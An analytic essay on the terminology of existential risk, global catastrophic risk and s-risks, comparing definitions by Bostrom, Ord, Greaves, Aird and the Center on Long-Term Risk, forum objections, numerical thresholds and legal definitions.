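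On a view where extra happy people do not make the future better, the same event might involve no loss of value. Arepo noticed that if everyone came to hold such a view, and so never left the Earth, a totalist would have to call that change of mind an existential catastrophe. Arepo strongly favoured totalist ethics but still thought it "needlessly biasing" to build this verdict into the vocabulary. The complaint is too strong, because neither Ord's definition nor Greaves's specifies what is valuable. Someone who sees no value in extra people can use either definition and deny that anything has gone wrong. The bias comes in when totalists apply the term as if their verdict followed from its meaning.

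The people who drew up the definitions already knew of this example. In the 2015 discussion, a commenter doubted whether losing a small chance of something enormously valuable should be called a catastrophe. The reply was that losing a small chance of colonising the galaxy was exactly the sort of thing Bostrom had in mind, and that the category should normally include getting stuck without further progress, even in a future with good lives for billions of people.

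A better argument against calling the failure to settle space an existential catastrophe is that it is not an event. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observed that under Bostrom's definition, failing to achieve something extremely good is a catastrophe, and they found it more natural to think in terms of events. They introduced the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that greatly increases expected value, such as the origin of life. If life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe failed to occur than that an existential catastrophe went on for billions of years.

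Greaves applied the same thought to space. The first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and perhaps an existential eucatastrophe, but humanity's never building one would not be an event. Something that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. Arepo's story does not say why the civilisation stays at home. This matters because a totalist can point to the day people pass an irreversible ban on leaving the Earth, but there may be no such day if they just never get round to leaving.

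Ord defended the word "catastrophe" with an analogy, which Aird quotes in his post for Convergence Analysis. Ord admitted that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it is far short of the best outcome. He compared this to parents choosing not to educate their child. Nobody suffers straight away, but the choice may lock in a catastrophic future for the child. The analogy fits a world that permanently fails to recognise some serious injustice, because the victims exist and are worse off than they should have been. It fits Arepo's civilisation less well, because the uneducated child is a real person who has lost something, whereas the people who might have lived on other planets never exist. One already needs something like the totalist view to see them as having lost anything, or to see the universe as worse without them.

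Greaves gave another argument against relying on how an event looks. People call the 2004 Boxing Day tsunami a catastrophe partly because the deaths were part of the tsunami. If an existential catastrophe also had to include the harm that makes it bad, even the standard examples would not qualify, because most of what makes extinction or a permanent dictatorship so bad comes in the long future afterward. An asteroid that killed everyone would certainly look catastrophic, but it would count as existential mainly because nobody would be alive in the centuries that followed.

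Arepo is therefore correct that these events need not look like catastrophes, and the people who defined the term intended this. But a newcomer could hardly guess it from the name, because in everyday speech a catastrophe is sudden and obvious. Cotton-Barratt and Ord mention that the word's classical sense was a sudden turn, which fits a dictatorship seizing power better than a civilisation slowly losing interest in space.

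### What "existential" suggests

Greaves addressed the objection to "existential" in a footnote. She had "some sympathy" with the complaint that many of these cases are not obviously about the existence of anything, but she thought it showed only that the broader concept, which would still need a definition, should ideally have a different name. She also replied that the term does concern the existence of something, namely a flourishing future for humanity. She kept the word for continuity with earlier discussions. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had similarly written of a regime that threatened "the existence of a prosperous future".

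The reply defends the word but makes it nearly meaningless, because almost any loss threatens the existence of something. A cancelled train threatens the existence of a weekend trip, but nobody would call that an existential risk. The word is informative only if listeners know what might cease to exist, and someone who hears "existential catastrophe" without further explanation will probably think of humanity.

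Ordinary English offers Greaves some support. Dictionary.com made "existential" its word of the year for 2019, and according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Dictionary.com chooses ‘existential’ as word of the year* (2019), influences on the choice included climate change, gun violence and the state of democracy. John Kelly, the site's senior research editor, said the word captured a sense of "grappling with our survival, both literally and figuratively". When Joe Biden called Donald Trump an existential threat to America that year, he meant that the country could lose the values that made it what it was, not that it would cease to exist. In this looser sense, a permanent dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe for humanity even if the population grew.

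Politicians and journalists use "existential" more loosely, for things that humanity could easily recover from. A country that loses its democracy, for example, can regain it later. In philosophy and popular psychology, an existential crisis is a loss of meaning or purpose. So a listener could take "existential" to mean that everyone might die, that something important is under serious threat, or that somebody is unsure what life is for. Bostrom's technical sense matches none of these, because it requires a permanent loss but allows people to survive.

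### How people actually use it

Aird's Convergence Analysis post links to two posts and a podcast that said "existential risk" when they meant the risk of extinction, and to two other places that used "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk" interchangeably. Aird also complained that people applied the term to events that would not come close to destroying most of humanity's potential. These examples are too few to show how common the mistakes are, but they show that some people narrow the term to extinction and others widen it to cover any global disaster. The name's similarity to "extinction" could explain only the narrowing.

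Aird, following Cotton-Barratt and Ord, recommended saying "extinction risk" whenever that is what one means. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought everyone would understand that phrase, whereas "existential risk" was jargon. This advice is easy to follow and leaves the wider term available for when it is needed. Others would go further and reserve "existential" for extinction.

Specialists sometimes deliberately use "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. In *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review for the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh quotes Bostrom's broad definition of existential risk and notes that it includes irrecoverable collapse and "some more esoteric dystopian scenarios". He limits the review's scope to existential risks that relate to extinction, and says that readers may therefore treat the terms as interchangeable.

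The name "existential catastrophe" can still cause confusion later on. In discussing engineered diseases, ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Millett and Snyder-Beattie's view that they are extremely unlikely to cause full human extinction with Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 for the coming century. But Ord's estimate is for existential catastrophe, which he defines more broadly than extinction. His estimate for extinction alone can be no higher than 1 in 30 and may be much lower, so some of the apparent disagreement may come from the different meanings of the two terms.

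Studies of public opinion also tend to equate existential risk with extinction. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* asked people how likely they thought human extinction was and how much the government should do to prevent it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 people, uses both "existential risk" and "extinction narratives" for one theme. That theme did worst at mobilising people in every demographic group, but the result doesn't show what they would have taken the word "existential" to mean. Other polls avoid the problem by asking about extinction in plain terms. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites a 2023 YouGov poll in which respondents chose up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 55% picked nuclear war.

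There appears to be no published survey of what ordinary readers understand by "existential risk" or "existential catastrophe". Claims about whether the name misleads the public therefore rest on intuition and on how people who write about the subject use the term.

The nearest thing to such a survey is another Rethink Priorities study, *Testing framings of EA and longtermism*, which measured how much people liked various terms. The researchers split about 2,100 American adults into three groups, which saw either only names such as "Existential Risk Reduction", only descriptions, or both. Everyone gave ratings on a seven-point scale, and the people who saw only names were told not to look anything up. Most of the names scored lower alone than with a description, largely because more people gave a neutral answer. The researchers thought this might be because the meaning of the names was unclear,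 but they did not test this.

"Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction" was among the better-liked names. The study cannot show whether people understood it differently from "Existential Risk Reduction", because the researchers described both terms in the same words, as a field that tries to reduce threats, such as pandemics and nuclear war, "that place civilization at risk".

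## The name "global catastrophe"

Arepo's comment that a global catastrophe may affect only part of the globe, or extend beyond it, was about geography. In the October 2022 post, Arepo repeated that a global catastrophe "isn't necessarily global", but the arguments there are about size and time.

### Whether it has to reach the whole globe

Bostrom and Cirkovic's rough guide counts a catastrophe as global if it causes 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of loss, even if some region of the world escapes. This fits ordinary English. People call the Second World War a world war although several countries stayed out of it, and a company can be global without having an office in every capital.

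A harder case is a disaster that kills more than 10 million people inside one country. The Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961 killed at least 15 million people, and some estimates are three times as high. China then had more than a fifth of the world's population, but hardly anyone outside it starved as a result. The famine was a global catastrophe by the numbers, but it is doubtful whether it fits the phrase they are meant to illustrate, serious damage "on a global scale". Arepo's charge holds for cases like this one, where an enormous number of people die in one country.

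Two other definitions would exclude the famine. *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, a page by the German disaster-reduction committee DKKV introducing another organisation's report, requires either severe effects on large numbers of people "across multiple continents" or a threat to the foundations of civilisation. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) ties the word "global" to how a disaster spreads. It breaks each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In a large asteroid impact, for example, the system is food production, the mechanism is a dust cloud that blocks sunlight everywhere, and the failure is that nobody could deflect the asteroid. The paper says that a regional crop failure with no such mechanism falls "far short" of a global catastrophic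 risk, and that the mechanism has to threaten most of humanity.

This gives "global" a clear meaning. It is also useful to people who want to prevent disasters, because the mechanism can be wind, an airline network, the internet or the spread of an idea, and each calls for different precautions. But it makes the category much narrower than Bostrom and Cirkovic's. Avin and colleagues also give no figure for how many people have to die, only "a significant portion" of humanity in severe cases.

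The other half of the objection is that a global catastrophe may extend beyond one globe. This has no present-day examples, since almost nobody lives off Earth, but it matters for a vocabulary meant to cover the long-term future. If people settle Mars, a war that devastates both planets will be more than global in the literal sense, and a disaster that wipes out a Martian base of 200 people will be global for Mars but far too small for the category. Bostrom and Cirkovic's measure would classify both events correctly because it counts deaths and losses, but the word "global" would then be a poor guide to which events qualify.

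### Covid-19 and the vague middle

Bostrom and Cirkovic thought 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage, as a major earthquake might cause, too little to count as a global catastrophe. Their clear example of one was a thousand times larger. They left the range between the two vague and saw no need yet for an exact cut-off. Baum (2009), reviewing the book for *Risk Analysis*, turned the clear example into the boundary by reporting that global catastrophes are events causing "roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damages or more". ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote in 2025 that global catastrophic risks still "lack a single crisp definition".

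Arepo used Covid-19 to test the markers, and was unsure whether longtermists treat it as a global catastrophe in practice. Whether it reaches 10 million deaths depends on how deaths are counted. Governments have reported about 7 million to the World Health Organization, which would put Covid in the vague range. But many countries missed most of their cases, so statisticians also estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected without the pandemic. The WHO estimates 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021 alone. Arepo thought the true toll was probably over 20 million, and the estimate from *The Economist*'s model, which includes later years, is also above 20 million.

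The economic marker gives a closer result. In January 2022 the International Monetary Fund projected that the pandemic would cost the world nearly 14 trillion dollars in lost output by the end of 2024, relative to its forecast from before the pandemic. Bostrom and Cirkovic's 10 trillion dollars, written in 2008, was equivalent to about 13 trillion by the time of the projection, after adjusting for American inflation. Covid narrowly passes, but a different forecast of the world without Covid could reverse the result.

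Since either marker is enough, Covid was a global catastrophe by Bostrom and Cirkovic's guide. It was also global in the everyday sense. Arepo suspected that some people who study such risks hesitate to call it a global catastrophe. If so, they presumably expect a catastrophe to be far worse than Covid was.

### Fixed sums and shares

Arepo's next objection is that a fixed sum means less as the economy grows. World output was about 34 trillion dollars in 2000 and about 111 trillion in 2024, so a loss of 10 trillion falls from

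$$\frac{10}{34} \approx 29\% \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{10}{111} \approx 9\%$$

of a year's output. A loss that would have been a historic depression at the start of the century is now closer to a very bad recession.

About half of this drift is inflation, which is easy to fix by stating the threshold in the dollars of a particular year. The rest is real growth, which would remain even then. Arepo put the growth of world output at about 2.5 times in twenty years and observed that, at a comparable rate, a 10 trillion dollar loss would barely be noticeable a century from now. Five such periods multiply output by $2.5^5 \approx 98$, which would make the same loss less than a thousandth of a year's output.

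The death threshold changes more slowly in relative terms. Ten million people were about one in 180 of those alive in 1918 and are about one in 820 today. A fixed number makes sense if the category is meant to measure harm to people, because ten million deaths are just as bad for those who die and their families however many others are alive. The share of the population matters more if the category is meant to reflect whether societies can keep working and recover, because a country that loses one person in a thousand still has nearly all its doctors, farmers and engineers.

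A threshold stated as a share avoids the drift. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) uses one for its own term, "global risk", which covers anything that would harm "a significant proportion of global GDP, population or natural resources". But it gives no figure, so a reader still cannot tell whether Covid qualifies.

Other writers have set the threshold at a tenth of humanity. With 8.2 billion people alive, that is 820 million deaths, about 80 times Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper marker. Covid killed about 0.25% of humanity, on an estimate of 20 million deaths, and the Second World War killed roughly 3%. The Black Death may have killed a tenth, but it never reached the Americas, so a catastrophe could meet even this threshold without being global in the literal sense. A disaster confined to India or China could also meet it, since each has well over a tenth of the world's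 people.

### The missing time limit

Arepo also objected to the lack of a time limit, since several past disasters might have met the markers, but most took many years or decades.

Without a time limit, almost any persistent harm eventually qualifies. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so they pass 10 million deaths in under nine years. A bad policy that lowered world output by half of one per cent would cost about 0.55 trillion dollars a year and pass 10 trillion in about 18 years. Few people would call either a catastrophe. One could require a catastrophe to be a single event, but somebody would then have to decide whether a long famine or a series of related wars is one event or several.

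A short time limit, by contrast, can exclude disasters that unfold slowly. AIDS has killed more than 40 million people since the early 1980s, but never close to 10 million in one year. A one-year limit would exclude it, although it is a single pandemic with a single cause and has reached every inhabited continent. Climate change, which appears on nearly every list of global catastrophic risks, could do most of its damage over a century.

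### Replacing the name with a number

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute needed unambiguous definitions for its forecasters, so it defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, and extinction as the human population falling below 5,000.

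The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median expert gave 20%. Both groups were answering the same question, so they disagreed about how likely the catastrophe is. Under Bostrom and Cirkovic's loose definition, some of the gap could have come from different ideas of what counts as a global catastrophe.

The gain disappears if a reader sees "a 20% chance of global catastrophe" and has the lower threshold in mind. At least three worldwide disasters in the twentieth century killed more than 10 million people: the two world wars and the Spanish flu. If such disasters keep arriving at random at that rate, the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 should bring about 2.3 of them, and the chance of at least one is

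$$1 - e^{-2.3} \approx 90\%.$$

This estimate is crude because the rate may change. But a forecaster could, without contradiction, give 90% for one meaning of "global catastrophe" and 9% for the other. Anyone who quotes a probability of global catastrophe therefore needs to state the threshold too.

The tournament's numerical threshold also excludes some severe disasters. It doesn't include economic loss, so a worldwide depression that ruined billions of people without killing many would not be a catastrophe. Neither would a war that killed 9% of humanity, or a famine that killed 12% over ten years. Similarly, because theaftermath doesn't affect the extinction threshold of 5,000 people, humanity would count as extinct if only 4,000 survived, even if they went on to repopulate the Earth. These cutoffs are reasonable for a question that a judge has to settle, but they would be strange boundaries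 for a concept, because nothing special happens at 10% or after five years.

### How the Global Challenges Foundation uses the term

The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish non-profit that works on global governance, has published reports on global catastrophic risks since 2016. Its 2016 edition, written with the Global Priorities Project in Oxford, set the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population or a comparable impact. The foreword to the latest edition, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026), sets no numerical threshold. It introduces the five "most threatening global catastrophic risks against human life on Earth": climate change, ecological collapse, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decision-making, and near-Earth asteroids. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2024* (2024) concentrated on the first three.

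The chapter on asteroids includes disasters much smaller than the threat to everyone that "against human life on Earth" suggests. An asteroid more than a kilometre across could change the global climate and threaten civilisation. One between 140 metres and a kilometre would devastate a region or a continent and kill millions, and one between 50 and 140 metres could destroy a city. The chapter's main case, the asteroid 2024 YR4, belongs to the smallest group. Astronomers found it in December 2024 and later measured it at about 60 metres across. For a time they gave it a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before new observations ruled out any significant danger. An impact could have caused severe blast damage up to 80 kilometres away, which would have been a terrible disaster for a city and its surroundings but might have killed nobody over an ocean or a desert.

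The response to 2024 YR4 was global. When the chance of impact passed 1%, the United Nations notified all its member states, and a group of 20 space agencies began to consider whether anyone needed to deflect the asteroid. Early on, the area at risk stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia, so no single country could treat the problem as its own. This suggests that "global" can also mean requiring global cooperation, which DKKV includes in its description of these risks. That is a sensible interest for a foundation concerned with governance, but the need for cooperation concerns who has to act and implies nothing about how many people would be hurt. Even a risk of a local disaster can require worldwide cooperation while nobody knows where it will strike.

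The other four risks stretch the term in a different way. The Foundation describes military AI as dangerous mainly because it could speed up a crisis, perhaps one involving nuclear weapons, until leaders lose control of it. That makes military AI more a possible cause of catastrophe than a kind of catastrophe. Ecological collapse and climate change may take decades, so they fit Bostrom and Cirkovic's open-ended markers better than the forecasting tournament's five-year limit.

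California's legislature set a far lower threshold in SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve particular conduct, such as a model evading its developer's control or giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon. Bostrom and Cirkovic's upper marker for deaths is 200,000 times as high, and even the earthquake they thought too small has a death toll 200 times California's threshold. SB 53 doesn't misuse the word "global", because it leaves it out, and a low threshold suits a law meant to make companies plan for accidents before they grow. Federal law does define "global catastrophic risk", but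 it refers to harm to civilisation on a global scale and gives no figure. Still, a reader of both literatures will find "catastrophic" applied both to a large industrial accident and to the death of 820 million people.

### Whether bigger means more important

Arepo's most basic objection would apply wherever the thresholds were set. Judging how much an event matters for the long-term future requires estimating its size, in deaths or dollars, and separately how likely its effects are to change the long term. Arepo argued that a focus on "catastrophes" assumes, before anyone has shown it, that larger events are more likely to have lasting effects. This is surely true, or nearly so, at the extreme, because extinction ends humanity's future. It is less clear that an event that kills 10 million people is more likely to do lasting harm than one that kills 10,000.

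Arepo suspected that the category had become a Schelling point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Its use may also stem partly from "maxipok", Bostrom's suggestion that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, by which he meant one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom offered this as a rule of thumb, but Arepo thought longtermists had come to treat it almost as a principle, without a rigorous defence.

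This objection doesn't count against the term itself. Bostrom and Cirkovic defined global catastrophes by the damage they do to human well-being, and someone who cares only about people alive today has good reason to want a word for disasters that kill 10 million of them. The objection does apply to longtermists who use the category as a stand-in for long-term importance, and they have some historical grounds for caution. The assassination in Sarajevo in 1914 killed two people and helped to start a world war, whereas the lasting political effects of the Spanish flu are hard to identify.

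Larger disasters still seem likely to be more dangerous for the long term, on average, because they put more strain on governments and food supplies. But even a strong correlation would not justify ignoring the smaller ones. Suppose that a disaster killing 10 million people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining humanity's prospects, and that one killing 10,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each large disaster is then a hundred times as dangerous as each small one. If the small ones happen 200 times as often, they still account for two thirds of the total risk, which a funder who considered only global catastrophes would overlook.

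## The names "suffering catastrophe" and "s-risk"

The words "existential" and "global" suggest more than the definitions require, while "suffering risk" suggests too little. The term is easy to understand, but it doesn't indicate scale, so it could also describe the risk a person takes by putting off a visit to the dentist.

In a question about terminology, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the name "suffering risk" was unclear. The user thought that most people would understand "existential risk" without a definition, since "existential" means relating to existence, but that nobody could tell from "suffering risk" that the suffering had to be astronomical. Smaller risks of suffering also had no name. A writer can call a meteor a "catastrophic risk" if it threatens widespread destruction and an "existential risk" if it threatens extinction, but the factory farming of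 aliens is an "s-risk" only if the suffering is astronomical, and there is no term for an amount that is merely large enough to deserve attention. The user had wasted time trying to decide whether a topic was an s-risk instead of writing about it.

The complaint about "suffering risk" is sound, but the user found "existential risk" clear partly because the definition covered only extinction and the collapse of civilisation. The name would have been more puzzling if the definition had included a happy dystopia.

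A researcher who had worked on s-risks suggested "catastrophic suffering risk" for risks that fall short of an s-risk. The user thought it odd that adding "catastrophic" should make a risk less bad, and the researcher agreed. The researcher also doubted that these lesser risks needed a standard name, because a risk just below the bar for an s-risk deserves the same treatment as one just above it, whereas a disaster that humanity can never recover from is sharply different from one it can recover from. But the researcher put the bar at the point where suffering outweighs everything good in the future, and that point does mark a difference, because beyond it extinction would be the better outcome.

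Aird's term "suffering catastrophe" partly fixes the problem, because "catastrophe" excludes minor suffering such as a toothache. But many people would also call a famine a catastrophe, and the suffering in a famine is far from astronomical in scale. The long form of "s-risk", "risk of astronomical suffering", does indicate the scale, but this is lost when people shorten it and then expand the "s" to "suffering". Writers could avoid most of the confusion by using the long form once before they abbreviate it.

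### From Earth's past to the expected future

In 2017, Daniel defined s-risks by comparing the suffering in a possible future with all the suffering on Earth so far. In December 2019 the Center on Long-Term Risk repeated this comparison, but warned that the definition might soon change. It now defines an s-risk as the risk of an event that would cause a "cosmically significant" amount of suffering. It judges significance relative to expected future suffering, which is the probability-weighted average across all possible futures.

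Lukas Gloor, who helped to write the Center's article on astronomical suffering, illustrated the difference with a galaxy-wide utopia in which people still have occasional headaches. To use invented numbers, suppose that all the suffering on Earth so far, including that of animals, equals $10^{33}$ hours of mild headache. The utopia has $10^{35}$ inhabitants, and each has ten hours of headache in a lifetime. Together they have $10^{36}$ hours, a thousand times Earth's total, so this very happy civilisation counts as a suffering catastrophe under the 2017 test.

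Now suppose that there is also a one in a thousand chance of a terrible future, with suffering equivalent to $10^{42}$ hours of headache. That possibility alone adds $10^{39}$ hours to expected future suffering. The utopia's headaches amount to

$$\frac{10^{36}}{10^{-3} \times 10^{42}} = \frac{1}{1000}$$

of this figure, so the utopia fails the later test.

The word "severe" could also have excluded the headaches. Daniel's talk specified severe suffering, but the version of the definition that Aird quoted in 2020 left the word out. Including it affects how s-risks relate to "hyperexistential" risks, which are risks of fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. LessWrong's entry *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)* used to say that some s-risks were not hyperexistential, because a universe full of mildly unhappy experiences would probably be an s-risk without being worse than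 death. An editor changed the example to severe suffering, and the entry now says that arguably all s-risks are hyperexistential.

### Gloor's two reasons

Gloor explained the change in a comment on Aird's post. His first reason was that calling the headache utopia an s-risk may suggest that people ought to prevent the whole future. Nobody at the Center had meant this, but he and his colleagues had received a lot of feedback over the years that it was off-putting.

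One such complaint concerned a fund whose mission was to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI. At the time, the Center's example of an s-risk was a future with $10^{25}$ unhappy individuals and $10^{35}$ happy ones, which a forum commenter thought would be a pretty amazing outcome. A fund manager agreed to change the wording, and added that almost everyone has reason to want a targeted cure for the remaining suffering in such a future, but very few value systems would favour removing the suffering in a way that also prevented the happiness.

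Gloor's second reason was that people may conclude that s-risks are unimportant if the term covers things that even strongly suffering-focused longtermists would not prioritize in practice. He thought that under the new definition, s-risks were unlikely to be negligible on most longtermist views, except possibly for people who consider a utopia as good as a dystopia is bad. He accepted that s-risks could still be negligible in practice for people without a strong focus on suffering, if very bad futures are very unlikely or nobody can find a promising way to prevent them.

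Aird found these reasons convincing and added the new definition to his post. The first is a good reason to stop applying "s-risk" to happy futures. The second reason is more awkward because it makes importance part of the definition. The claim that s-risks matter then becomes easier to defend but less informative, since the definition has already excluded many of the cases that might not matter.

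### What the relative test costs

The new wording is ambiguous, as another forum commenter noticed. On one reading, an event is an s-risk only if its occurrence would substantially raise expected future suffering, which rules out any event that is already almost certain to happen. Suppose an event is 99% likely and would cause 100 units of suffering, and everything else in the future adds 1 unit. Expected future suffering is then $0.99 \times 100 + 1 = 100$ units, and the event's occurrence would raise it only to 101.

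The commenter suggested two ways to avoid this problem, both of which make the event an s-risk. One is to compare the future in which the event happens with the future in which it doesn't, which gives a difference of 100 units. The other is to compare the event with the suffering expected from other causes, here 1 unit.

But whether an event qualifies still depends on forecasts about other events. Suppose one event has a 1% chance of happening and would cause 100 units of suffering, and a much worse one has a one in a million chance and would cause a million units. Each adds 1 unit to expected future suffering. The smaller event would cause 50 times the total of 2 units, so it is clearly an s-risk. If new evidence then raises the chance of the worse event to one in ten, expected future suffering rises to about 100,000 units. The smaller event would cause only a thousandth of that, so it is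 no longer an s-risk, even though its own probability and severity haven't changed.

The more suffering people expect in the future, the more something must therefore involve to count as an s-risk. Someone who expected enough suffering could correctly say that a plan to enslave an entire planet forever was not an s-risk. The threshold falls when people expect less suffering. If the headache utopia were certain to happen, its headaches would make up all expected future suffering, and it could again count as an s-risk.

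This is mostly reasonable for deciding how to spend money, since a tiny part of a problem usually deserves a tiny part of the budget. But it is inconvenient in a name, because two people can agree about ethics and about everything an event would do, and still disagree about whether it is an s-risk because one of them is more worried about something else.

If distant galaxies contained enough suffering that nobody on Earth could influence, nothing humans did would be significant by comparison. The Center therefore counts only "action-relevant" suffering, which DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* explains as suffering over which intelligent life from Earth may have some control.

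The comparison with Earth's past also has problems. One reader of the Center's research imagined a future from 1950s science fiction in which people settle many planets and turn them into near-copies of Earth. With enough planets, the total suffering would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far, but the reader was not sure that this future was bad enough to belong with the others.

In a review of Tobias Baumann's *Avoiding the Worst*, Rozas (2023) argues that the comparison with the past is both too wide and too narrow. It includes a future of amazing lives in which everyone feels a very mild discomfort for a few minutes, but excludes the rise of factory farming. DiGiovanni writes that about 70 billion land animals a year were being killed for meat by 2020, and thinks it plausible that factory farming accounts for a large fraction of all the suffering in Earth's history, but even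 that would not make its total vastly greater than all the suffering before it.

Under the relative test, whether factory farming counts as an s-risk depends on what people expected at the time. Someone in 1900 could have called it one if they assumed that humanity would stay on Earth, but not if they foresaw galaxies full of suffering minds.

Rozas would prefer to define s-risks as future scenarios that may bring about "substantial amounts of suffering". The name would then fit its meaning, and the forum user could write about farmed aliens without worrying whether their suffering meets the threshold. But a bad enough war or epidemic would also be an s-risk, and people who study the astronomical cases would need a new word for them.

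### What the organisations use now

The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the relative definition in its main article and in DiGiovanni's guide, but it has not updated all of its older material. The published version of Daniel's talk has the new definition at the top and the 2017 one further down. The article on astronomical suffering still counts $10^{25}$ unhappy beings among $10^{35}$ happy ones as an s-risk, although the relative test would exclude this case for anyone who already expects far more unhappy beings than that. The organisation's forum profile, *Center on Long-Term Risk*, explains "s-risk" in passing as suffering "on an unprecedented scale".

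The Center on Long-Term Risk has also stopped using "s-risk" in its most prominent description of itself. As of 2026, its *About us* page gives its goal as addressing "worst-case risks" from advanced AI. Outsiders will find that phrase easier to understand, but it doesn't mention suffering, which comes up only further down the page, under the organisation's values.

The Center for Reducing Suffering, a separate organisation, mostly still defines s-risks by comparison with past suffering. *Facing Up to the Worst*, its invitation to a course that began in early 2026, defines them as scenarios with severe suffering on an astronomical scale, "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth". Under this definition, a dystopia qualifies only if its suffering reaches that scale, as it might if space colonisation spread it to other planets. Baumann's *S-risk FAQ* (2017), on the organisation's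 website, gives the relative definition in its first answer and the older one further down, where it compares s-risks with existential risks.

Both organisations' current definitions would normally exclude the headache utopia, the Center for Reducing Suffering's because headaches are not severe enough, and the Center on Long-Term Risk's because they are too small a part of the suffering one should expect. The definitions can give different results for an event that would cause severe suffering a thousand times as great as Earth's past total. The Center for Reducing Suffering would call this an s-risk whatever else the future held. Under the Center on Long-Term Risk's definition, it would not be an s-risk for somebody who already expected a million times Earth's past total from other causes.

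### How suffering weighs against happiness

Arepo made a different objection in the October 2022 post, that the category depends on one's moral values. A population ethic is a view about the value of different possible populations, and a negative-leaning one gives great weight to suffering. Arepo thought that on a sufficiently negative-leaning ethic, even a universe of happy people would be a suffering catastrophe if they sometimes felt briefly sad about their ancestors. A generally great universe with some serious long-term suffering would qualify on a milder negative-leaning view. Arepo thought it was often more helpful to discuss specific scenarios, such as the systematic oppression of animals, and asked people who talk about suffering catastrophes or s-risks to state which population ethic they have in mind.

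Arepo is not quite right about the definitions. Aird's definition, like both of the Center on Long-Term Risk's, measures suffering without subtracting any happiness, so the exchange rate between the two cannot affect whether an event qualifies. Values still matter in other ways, for example in deciding whether a great many mild pains add up to something as bad as torture, or whether the suffering of insects counts. But the objection applies to the forum researcher's use of "s-risk" only for cases where suffering outweighs the good in the future. It also applies to the word "catastrophe", since most people would hesitate to use it for a universe they considered wonderful on the whole.

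Baumann describes a pair of ratios, which he credits to David Althaus, that would make Arepo's request easy to meet. The first, $N$, is how many units of happiness it takes to make up for one unit of suffering. The second, $E$, is how many units of suffering one expects for each unit of happiness. The future is bad on balance if

$$N \times E > 1.$$

A speaker can tell the audience most of what they need to know by describing the universe that is one quarter full of suffering as a catastrophe and giving a value for $N$.

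### Whether "humanity" hides other sufferers

The name "suffering catastrophe" has an advantage over the other two because it covers any being that can suffer. Bostrom and Cirkovic defined global catastrophes by damage to human well-being, and Ord defined existential catastrophes by the potential of humanity. In the comments on Arepo's post, the user Fai asked why longtermists write about "humanity" and "future people" instead of "all sentient beings", and guessed that the reason was more strategic than conceptual.

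Another user, Pablo, replied that leading longtermists did not use the terms in a biased way, and quoted Ord's explanation. Ord defined potential in terms of humanity because humans are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and arguments. If humanity fails, the world loses its capacity to push towards what is best or just. Humanity's potential consists of what humans can achieve by acting together, and the value of those achievements depends partly on how they affect non-humans. Ord's "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to.

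Fai was not persuaded, because many readers never see the explanation and some who do may still picture a future of humans. Fai also argued that even if only humans can help other beings, that is no reason to say "future people" matter morally when one means that future sentient beings do. Fai suspected that longtermists were trying to seem less strange, or to avoid defending two contested philosophical positions at once. Those might be sound reasons, but Fai worried that the habit would entrench a human-centred outlook. Prominent longtermists had estimated how many humans might live in the future, and according to Fai, William MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* gave numbers for past and present animals but not for future ones.

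Arepo answered that "people" is easier to say, and that philosophers have long used "person" for more than *Homo sapiens*. Fai compared "people" with "mankind", which was also familiar and short, but writers replaced it with "humanity" because it could seem to leave women out.

Fai's argument about "future people" is stronger than Ord's. Ord's explanation is about who can act morally, but "future people" usually refers to those whose lives will go well or badly, and many of them may not be human. The examples show that some longtermists gave little attention to future animals, but not that the vocabulary caused this.

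Pablo conceded much of this and distinguished two possible misunderstandings. Readers may take "future people" to exclude animals, which writers can prevent by saying "future sentient beings". They may also take "humanity's potential" to mean the good humans could experience rather than the good they could bring about. Pablo knew of no adequate replacement for that phrase. The best suggestion was "the potential of human agency", which Pablo admitted does not sound very natural.

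## Proposals to keep "existential" for extinction

Many people take "existential" to refer to extinction, so one proposal is to reserve the word for extinction and find another name for the other catastrophes it covers. American law already defines existential risk only in terms of extinction. The definition appears in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. The Act requires a government report on the greatest dangers to humanity every ten years.

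### The American law

The Act's definitions are now in the *Domestic Security* title of the U.S. Code. They define an existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction" and a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". "Potential" here means possibility, whereas in Ord's definition it means the futures still open to humanity.

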